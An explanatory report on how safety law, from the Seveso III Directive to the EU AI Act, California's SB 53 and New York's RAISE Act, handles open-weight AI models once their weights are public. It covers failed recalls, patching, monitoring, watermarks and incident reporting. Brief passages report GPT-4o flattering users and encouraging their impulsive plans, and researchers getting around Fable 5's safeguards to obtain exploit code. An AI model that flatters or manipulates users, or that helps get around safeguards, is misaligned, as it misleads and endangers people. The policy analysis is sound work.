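# Safety duties for open-weight AI models when no operator remains in control

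## What is an open-weight release, and what does safety law expect of an operator?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to a user's input. Many of the best-known AI systems are instead hosted models, whose weights stay on servers belonging to the developer or a partner, and people use them through an app, a website or a programming interface. The difference matters for safety because much safety law names a person in charge of a hazard and gives that person duties for as long as the hazard lasts. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody is in charge of all the copies.

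A language model produces text through a long calculation. Software breaks the user's text into pieces called tokens, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and combines those numbers with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The calculation works the same way whoever runs it, so anyone with the weights, a freely available program to run them and enough hardware has a working model, with no need for a password or a connection to the developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the product of a very resource-intensive training process. A person who copies the file gets the benefit of that training without having to repeat it.

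People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and some of the code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats openness as a spectrum but counts the publication of weights alone as an open release. It notes that a developer can release a hosted model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. It also lists benefits of open weights, including that a hospital or bank can run the model without sending its data anywhere, researchers can study the model's internals, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it.

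### From the developer to the end user

Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful example to follow down the chain. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model in October 2026 and promised in its launch post to release the full weights by 4 November. The files appeared as promised on Hugging Face, the best-known repository for AI models. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. At one byte per parameter, the download would be about 2.8 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running a model this large takes specialised hardware.

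Before release, the developer controls the training data, the safety training, the tests, the licence and the decision to publish. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before it released the weights. While K3.1 Pro was only a hosted model, Moonshot could monitor how people used it, block accounts, change the model or switch it off. It still has those powers over its own service but not over copies on other people's machines, where its remaining control is mostly the licence. Özcan and colleagues consider licences hard to enforce, and cite reports that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work that the licence terms prohibited.

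A repository such as Hugging Face can refuse an upload, attach conditions to a download or take a page down, but it cannot delete the copies people already have, and any of those people can post the file elsewhere.

A modifier changes the published weights, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Moonshot did something similar on a much larger scale when it produced K3.1 Pro by giving its own Kimi K3 a great deal of extra training. K3's weights were already public by then. Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, reports that they were released on 27 July and that developers could download, fine-tune and deploy them, so an outsider with enough computing power could have tried the same thing. The modifier decides what the derivative learns, which of the original safeguards it keeps and whether to publish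 it. Modifiers remove some safeguards deliberately and lose others by accident. Tse and colleagues report that even fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training.

The next party in the chain is the inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers for other people. It chooses which version to run, what to filter, what records to keep and who may have an account, so for its own customers it holds much of the control that Moonshot had in October. Moonshot has good reason to want such providers, because publishing the weights lets other organisations serve demand that it can't meet itself. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within three days of unveiling K3 in July because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Huawei has since announced support for running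 K3.1 Pro on two of its lines of AI hardware.

An end user who goes through a provider controls only what to ask and what to do with the answer, but one with suitable hardware can download the weights and act as modifier, provider and user at once. Companies advertise this freedom when they release open weights. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it told customers they could run it on their own hardware or customise it with their own data.

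### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), an opinion piece from September, named Kimi K3, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. K3.1 Pro has since overtaken them, and Ergo now leads among American models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures in days how far open-weight models trail the best hosted models. He took each open-weight model's score on an index built for comparisons over time and found the first day on which a publicly available hosted model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo had 323, which put it 177 days behind. The leading hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The lag at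 release has varied without a clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. These figures exclude models that companies have built but not released, so open-weight models are probably further behind the strongest models in existence.

Open-weight models are close behind the leading model on some kinds of work and far behind on others, so the measured gap depends heavily on the test. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, gave K3.1 Pro 46 points on its main index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 each, below Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader was 12 points, up from 3 on the previous version of the index. The new version draws more heavily on private questions and held-out answers, so part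 of the increase comes from the change in the index. K3.1 Pro beat every other model on a test of work in a computer terminal, with 67%, but scored 34% on a test of scientific research tasks where the leader scored 63%. Amazon's results also varied by test. Ergo and K3.1 Pro both beat Claude Opus 5.5 on a public coding benchmark, but on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon had kept out of Ergo's training, Ergo scored 65 and Opus 85.

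For safety, the lag in dangerous skills matters more than the general average. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that the lag for cyberattacks is four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. For the new estimate, testers gave models 70 short hacking tasks, graded from novice to expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The testers also tried the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted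 model almost seven months older.

The estimate is uncertain. AISI regards the network exercise as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. The comparison excludes Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two hosted models that made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI does not claim to know how soon an open-weight model will match them. Defenders can use the estimate as a rough guide to how much warning they will have. A skill that first appears in a hosted model, where a company can watch for misuse and cut off access, may be available a few months later in an open-weight model whose use no company monitors.

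### What Seveso III asks of an operator

The law on chemical plants is a good example of a full set of duties for the person in control. The EU's Seveso III Directive, EU (2012), takes its popular name from the Italian town where an industrial accident released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. It covers sites that hold listed dangerous substances above set quantities, with heavier duties for "upper-tier" sites, which hold more. It does not cover software, but AI statutes now require some similar things of developers, including incident reports.

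The directive gives public authorities many tasks, including inspections, land-use planning around sites and emergency plans for the surroundings. The operator is responsible for preventing accidents at the site itself. The directive defines the operator as the person or company that operates or controls the site, and national law can extend the definition to whoever holds the decisive economic or decision-making power over how the site functions. The operator must take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to prove to the authority at any time that it has done so. It performs some of its more specific duties once and others for as long as the hazard lasts.

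| Duty | One-time part | Continuing part |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Before construction or operation, tell the authority who runs the site, where it is, and what substances it holds and in what quantity | Give advance notice of significant changes and of permanent closure |
| Prevention policy | Write down aims, principles and management responsibilities | Carry the policy out and review it at least every five years |
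| Safety report (upper tier) | Before construction or operation, show what major accidents could happen and what measures will prevent them | Review it at least every five years, after a major accident, and when new facts or knowledge justify it |
| Emergency plan (upper tier) | Before operation, draw up a plan for the site and give the authority what it needs to plan for the surroundings | Review and test the plan at least every three years, and put it into effect without delay in an accident |
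| Inspection | None | Give inspectors all necessary assistance and act on their findings |
| Accident reporting | None | After a major accident, report the circumstances, the substances, the likely effects, the emergency measures and the steps against a repeat |
| Prohibition of use | Obey an order not to open | Obey an order to stop |

Most of these duties continue after a plant opens. The operator must keep even documents that look like one-time paperwork accurate, and it must review its notification, policy and safety report before making a modification with significant consequences for safety. It must also be able to report accidents throughout the life of the site, even if none ever happens.

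Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless the authority has set a different schedule based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. They send the operator their conclusions within four months, and return within six months if they have found an important breach. The state must prohibit the use of a site, or the part concerned, if the operator's safety measures are "seriously deficient". It may also do so if the operator has not submitted its notification or reports on time. The operator can appeal against a prohibition.

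### What the continuing duties presuppose

The continuing duties only work if there is a known site, a known operator and the power to stop operations. People drafting a law on chemical plants could assume all three, because a chemical plant has them.

The directive's basic unit is the establishment, "the whole location under the control of an operator where dangerous substances are present". Inspectors need a site to visit, and an emergency plan needs a boundary between the site and its surroundings. An operator learns of an accident because it happens on the premises. Once a substance leaves by road, rail, ship or pipeline, transport rules apply instead of the directive. Sending a substance out reduces the plant's stock, whereas downloading K3.1 Pro leaves the original file intact and creates another complete copy, at a location that nobody has to report.

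All the duties in the table require a known operator, because somebody has to review the policy, rehearse the plan and answer the inspector. Moonshot would fit the directive's definition of an operator quite well for its own service, because it runs the machines and decides what happens on them. An inference provider in another country would fit it for its own machines, and so would a hobbyist with a copy at home. But each of them controls only their own copy and can't take responsibility for the others.

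A prohibition order works because its recipient can shut the plant, which limits the danger to whatever remains in the tanks. The same order could require Moonshot to close its service and remove the files from its own download page, but copies already on other people's computers would keep working.

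## What can a developer no longer do once the weights are public?

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it, repair it and watch how people use it. OpenAI did all three within a week in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, then monitored early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

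OpenAI had tested the update before release. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The fault became clear only in real use, when OpenAI could still roll the update back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

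### Recall

A developer can recall a hosted model by stopping its servers from answering requests. Customers don't have to cooperate, because they never had a copy of the model. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which was limited to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, three days after releasing them, it received a Commerce Department directive, issued under export-control law, that barred foreign nationals from using either model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

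Anthropic complied but objected. The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. A hosted model can be restored, so a developer or a government can withdraw it while the facts are still in dispute. If the June order was a mistake, users lost less than three weeks of access.

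Moonshot had the same power over Kimi K3 for only the eleven days between launching the model and publishing its weights, according to the dates in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Since then it has only been able to limit further downloads. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends halting downloads of a model that proves harmful, because this slows its spread.

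### What happened to withdrawn weights

Several developers have tried to withdraw a model's weights, or at least to distance themselves from the model, but copies have stayed in circulation each time. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted the files publicly online, and Meta's takedown notices did not stop them from circulating.

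Microsoft acted faster with WizardLM-2 in April 2024. Its researchers deleted the model a few hours after publishing it because they had missed a required toxicity test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Android Authority noted that the model's Discord channel appeared to contain a link to multiple mirrors. OctoAI, an inference provider, had added WizardLM-2 to its service almost immediately and was still offering it after Microsoft's withdrawal, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", which did not identify it as the withdrawn model.

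In August 2024 Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face, but users posted copies of it. In 2025 Google withdrew Gemma only from AI Studio, its web tool for developers, after a US senator complained that the model had invented an accusation against her. The withdrawal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

The most recent case is Mage-Flow, a small image model from Microsoft. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes its release in July 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute it. By about the end of that month, the official page had disappeared from Hugging Face. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* now offers an unmodified copy on the same site, with checksums for verifying the files. The uploader promises to delete the copy if a rights holder asks, but other people who downloaded the model have not promised this.

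A repository can run into the same problem when it removes models itself. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media found that users organised an archive before the ban took effect and moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Some developers never have a central download page to close. The French company Mistral released its first model as a torrent, which people download in pieces from one another's computers. 404 Media called the model "undeletable" for this reason in the headline of *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*.

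A recall can fail even if almost every holder complies, because one surviving copy is enough for misuse and its holder can make more. Suppose that 10,000 copies of a model exist and that each holder independently has a 99.9% chance of deleting theirs. On average ten copies survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. Even a 50% chance of eliminating every copy would require a deletion probability of about 99.993% for each one.

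The odds are much better when there are few copies. If each of 100 copies has the same 99.9% probability of being deleted, the chance that none survives is about 90%. This is a reason to act early, which might help with a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, since few people have the hardware to run it. But 99.9% is a generous assumption. If the probability is 90% for each copy, the chance that none survives falls to about 0.003%. The probability also varies by holder, because a hospital would probably respond to a recall notice but someone who wanted the model for a crime would ignore it.

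### Patching

A developer that hosts its model can repair it without asking anyone to install anything, as OpenAI did when it changed the system prompt. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block the dangerous ones. The June dispute began after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise their technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model.

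The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, but Anthropic can adjust that too. When Fable 5's biology classifier was blocking legitimate research, Anthropic took expert advice, rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Developers can therefore use experience to improve a hosted safeguard that starts out too strict or too loose.

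A developer can publish a classifier alongside open weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can leave it out. The developer's remaining option is to publish corrected weights and hope that people switch to them. Some users of ordinary software also don't install updates, but they usually have a reason to install them, because the flaw exposes their own computers. When a flaw in an AI model makes it useful for crime, the flaw endangers other people, and the criminal has every reason to keep the old version.

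Switching to a new version can also be a lot of work for people who mean well. A company that has fine-tuned the old version has to repeat that work on the new one, and anyone using the company's derivative has to wait for it. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, in several jurisdictions. A correction can stall at any of these stages. New versions are still worth publishing because many holders want a safer model and a correction can protect them from accidents, though it does much less to prevent deliberate misuse.

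### Monitoring

The host of a model receives every request, so it can keep records, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. For Fable 5, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data to study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, despite what it said were real drawbacks with customers. The company suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It therefore tried to make sure that any jailbreak would be narrow or take substantial resources to find, and relied on monitoring to catch those that succeeded. A developer cannot use that strategy for published weights because it doesn't see the requests.

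Monitoring is incomplete even for hosted systems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed the field for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. They held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, divides monitoring into six kinds:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
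- operations: whether the service runs consistently
- human factors: how people interact with the system, and whether its outputs are clear and of good quality
- security: whether it is vulnerable to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant laws and standards
- large-scale impacts: how it affects people more widely

The workshop participants complained of a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, and some worried that it would invade users' privacy. When another business builds a model into its product, the developer does not know how people use the model unless that business monitors use and shares what it learns. Privacy commitments to corporate customers can prevent the developer from getting this information.

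Those difficulties face organisations that have a running system to observe. Rao and colleagues exclude the spread of models from their report, so it gives little help to a developer trying to find out who has its weights. An inference provider could do most of the six kinds of monitoring on its own service. The model's developer can still test its own copy, and any fault it finds will also be in every unmodified copy.

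Outsiders can do this testing too. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Publication may help people find faults, especially those that can only be found with access to a model's internals. But tests on a copy show only what the model can do, not whether somebody elsewhere is using it to plan an attack.

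### Download counts, tracing and watermarks

Download counts give a developer some idea of how far a model has spread. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. That shows heavy demand, but it is not a count of users or surviving copies, since one person may download the same files many times and a whole company may share a single download. The figure also excludes copies that people pass on privately or by torrent. Even a public copy on the main repository can go uncounted, as Hugging Face does not track downloads of M-vdBerg's copy of Mage-Flow.

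Researchers can also try to trace derivatives. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of the original model recognisable, so a statistical comparison of two sets of weights can indicate whether one came from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that checking a whole repository with current methods would require millions of comparisons, with potentially thousands of new models arriving every day. The methods are also less reliable when a model combines several parents, when it was distilled (trained on an older model's outputs), or when someone has tried to hide its origin. Most need the derivative's weights, so they cannot find a model that its owner keeps private.

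Watermarks are another way to identify a model. Some developers add a hidden signal as the model generates text, but this depends on software that a user can switch off. Developers can also build a more durable mark into the weights, either as an unusual behaviour they can test for or as a faint pattern in the numbers. Even these marks can be lost in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which common modifications, including fine-tuning and compression, made watermarks for attributing content undetectable. An investigator who finds no watermark therefore can't conclude that the text came from another model.

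The UK AI Security Institute compares tracing and watermarking to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which helps investigators even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving prints. It thinks the main obstacle to using these techniques is getting them built into the platforms that distribute models. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for the most-downloaded model families of 2025, one from each of ten organisations, and for several image and video models linked to deepfakes. None of the documents mentioned techniques for tracing the model. Some developers may use such techniques without saying so, but outsiders cannot rely on marks they don't know about.

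### Do old models stop mattering?

One counterargument is that failed recalls matter less as models improve, because most people move to newer models and a copy of an old one adds little risk if something better is freely available. The UK AI Security Institute partly supports this view by suggesting that developers replace a withdrawn model with a safer one to make the original obsolete sooner. Replacement can be quick, as when Moonshot's K3.1 Pro overtook its Kimi K3 within about three months.

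A model's usefulness for a particular crime depends on what it can do, which doesn't change when newer models come out. In June, Anthropic tested other models on the exploit task from the Amazon report. All of them, including the older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. This shows that an attacker with a simple job may not need the latest model. The task was easy, so the result doesn't show that old models can match new ones at serious hacking.

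Image models provide longer-term evidence. Casper and colleagues include Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family first released in 2022, among the models that Hawkins, Kamachee and their colleagues identified in 2025 as common tools for making deepfakes, even though far better image models existed by then. This is only one family, and old models may stay useful for deepfakes unusually long, because a fake image does not have to be very good to humiliate somebody. Hacking is probably different because software, unlike a person's face, can be updated. Defenders gradually fix the flaws that an old model can find, so the model becomes less useful to attackers, provided that people install the fixes.

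The reply also depends on the newer model being safer. If its weights are public too, and it is more capable and just as easy to misuse, the old copies matter less only because a more dangerous model is available.

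## Which continuing duties are left with nobody to perform them?

The EU's AI Act places its duties for large models on the "provider", whereas Seveso III ties its duties to control. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A company that has done this still meets the definition however many copies are in circulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a first upload to a public repository as placing the model on the market, and the developer rather than the repository as the provider. Moonshot therefore remains the provider of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the EU, even though it controls only its own copy.

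The Act seldom leaves a duty without a holder. More often, the holder can no longer do what the duty requires, and the people running copies of the model have much lighter duties. The Act calls those who use AI systems "deployers" but excludes anyone using them in a personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist running K3.1 Pro at home is not a deployer.

### Documentation and the open-source exemption

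*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer can do all of this after publishing the weights, since the work concerns its own records and training data. The guidelines require the developer to keep the documentation up to date for the model's whole life, which starts with the main training run and includes the time people are using it.

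A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights with information on the model's architecture and use does not have to keep the technical documentation or supply the information for other companies. If it is based outside the EU, it does not have to appoint a representative there either. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. Under the Commission's interpretation, a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use, caps the number of users or charges for access, but it can include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

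This exemption has little to do with loss of control. The Commission justifies it on the grounds that open models help research and are already fairly transparent. The exemption removes paperwork that a developer could easily have kept doing. The duties that publication makes difficult apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the exemption does not cover.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists this threshold as under review. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token of training text. K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would therefore pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a large model. Its developer could argue that the model is not among the most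 advanced, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for removing a model from the systemic-risk class. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission.

### Testing, mitigation and security

For systemic-risk models, *Article 55*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, also requires the developer to test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. Under the guidelines, risk assessment and mitigation should continue throughout the model's life. Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose Safety and Security chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission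 that its own methods are adequate.

The developer can largely continue testing a model after publishing its weights because it keeps a copy. Under the Code, signatories update their report on a model when they have good reason to think its risks are no longer acceptable, and at least every six months for their most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed. An update may be needed after further training, access to new tools or an increase in the computing power available at the time of use. A host controls all of these on its own service, but once the weights are published, anyone modifying the model can make the same changes without telling the developer.

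Publication affects some kinds of mitigation more than others. The developer does some of the work before release, by filtering the training data and teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Until it publishes the weights, it can also stage access, for example by starting with a hosted service. After that it can still offer safety tools, but whoever runs each copy decides whether to filter inputs and outputs.

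The Code deals with some of this in advance. Safeguards must resist jailbreaks and fine-tuning well enough to suit the developer's plans for distributing the model, and the safety margin must allow for the possibility that others will switch safeguards off. Özcan and colleagues read the Code as steering open-weight developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring a model after release is so difficult.

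The security duty is the one that most clearly ends at publication, because there is then nothing left to steal. Signatories must protect a model's weights against theft and unauthorised access until they publish or securely delete them. The Code also exempts from this duty any model that is less capable than one available for download, so Moonshot's publication of K3.1 Pro may have ended other companies' commitment to guard their weaker hosted models. The exemption probably exists because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. That makes sense if the hosted model is worse at everything, but K3.1 Pro's results vary widely between kinds of work, so a hosted model with a lower overall score could still be worth stealing for one dangerous skill.

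### Monitoring and incident reports

Several of the Code's examples of monitoring after release don't require a developer to read users' requests or access their machines: feedback forms, bug bounties, public leaderboards, studies with outside researchers, and searches of software repositories, known malware and online forums for signs of how people are using the model. Moonshot could do any of these for K3.1 Pro.

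Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and publication makes this easier because a public download can count as access. They must also offer evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, which a developer may not have published.

It is less clear when monitoring may stop. Samwald and colleagues define it as lasting until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market", but do not specify whose supply counts. Other companies may keep supplying a model after its developer withdraws it, as OctoAI did when Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2. If only the developer's own supply counts, a developer could end its monitoring by closing the download page, even while thousands of copies remained in use. If anyone's commercial supply counts, the duty could last for years after the developer lost interest in the model.

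Incident reporting has firmer deadlines. The clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it:

| Consequence | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

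Suppose a criminal uses a private copy of K3.1 Pro to break into a hospital's computers in January, and in June the police announce that they found the model on the suspect's laptop. If Moonshot had signed the Code, it would have five days to report the attack after learning of the announcement. It could report the date, the victim and the harm, but probably not the prompts, which the Code asks for in a fuller account of the cause. Signatories report to the best of their knowledge, however, and may say what information is missing.

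The duty therefore becomes harder but not impossible. Signatories also have to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and tell modifiers and users how to report them. Even so, a developer will learn of an attack only if somebody identifies the model used and reports it, and a competent attacker has no reason to do either.

Closing a case is also harder for an open-weight developer than for a host. Signatories must update an initial report at least every four weeks until the incident is "resolved", which requires corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to mitigate the related systemic risks. A host can fix its service and file a final report, but if an open-weight developer publishes a corrected model, the version used in the attack still works. A regulator could accept the corrected model as enough or treat the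 case as open indefinitely.

### What could a recall mean for a downloaded file?

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any safety commitments offered there legally binding. The Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

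Article 3 defines recall only for AI systems, the products built around models. Recall means any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal means any measure aiming to stop further supply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, still contains the recall definition.

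A court could apply these definitions to models by analogy, but they fit a downloaded file badly. Someone who sends a file back can keep a copy, and the developer cannot disable that copy remotely. In practice, a developer recalling a model would close its own service and download page, ask repositories to remove other copies, contact the companies it knows are using the model, publish a warning and perhaps offer a safer replacement.

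Whether that would satisfy the law depends on the word "aiming". Read literally, it requires only that the developer try to recall the model, so a developer that ran such a campaign would have complied even if thousands of copies survived. If recall means that the copies must stop working, any developer who publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model risks an order that nobody can carry out. The literal reading seems more likely, because the other would in effect ban open-weight release of these models, and the Act expressly provides for open-source models with systemic risk.

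Withdrawal works better because it concerns future supply. But Article 93 only covers requests to providers, so the Commission cannot use it to order an independent repository or inference provider to remove a model. Restriction before publication works best. If the Commission had asked Moonshot to postpone releasing Kimi K3's weights during the eleven days when the company only hosted the model, every copy could have stayed under Moonshot's control.

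Signatories of the Code have also promised to restrict, withdraw or recall a model themselves if its risks become unacceptable. A restriction could be a change to the licence, for example, but new terms for published weights would normally bind only people who download the model afterwards. A developer that has used a permissive licence can therefore expect little from changing it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

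The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission has not published the full list, so it is unclear how many of the recipients are open-weight developers.

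The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026) considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention recall in connection with specific incidents.

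We can infer little from these incidents about how the Commission would treat published weights. They happened while the companies were testing the models, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), so each developer could still have switched its model off. The article is mainly about the period before release, when it is uncertain whether the Act applies, because its duties start when a developer places a model on the market. The Commission has so far used its powers to ask questions and has not tried to recall a model from people who already have the file.

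### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. Most of its duties fall on developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they deploy a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses, its restrictions and their assessment of catastrophic risks. "Deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

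A developer can keep all of these promises after publication, because they concern its own documents and conduct. The drafters seem to have considered published weights in at least one provision, which requires the framework to explain how the developer secures *unreleased* weights. California's security duty therefore ends with publication, like the one in the EU Code.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some of the listed incidents make little sense for open weights, such as unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, since anyone may access a published file. Harm from a catastrophic risk is also listed, and it covers published models as well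 as hosted ones. Members of the public can report incidents too, which is useful when a victim or a security firm learns of an attack before the developer does. SB 53 gives no official the power to recall a model.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The agreed version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the developers. The deadline is much shorter than California's, but the duty to report still depends on the developer finding out about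 the incident.

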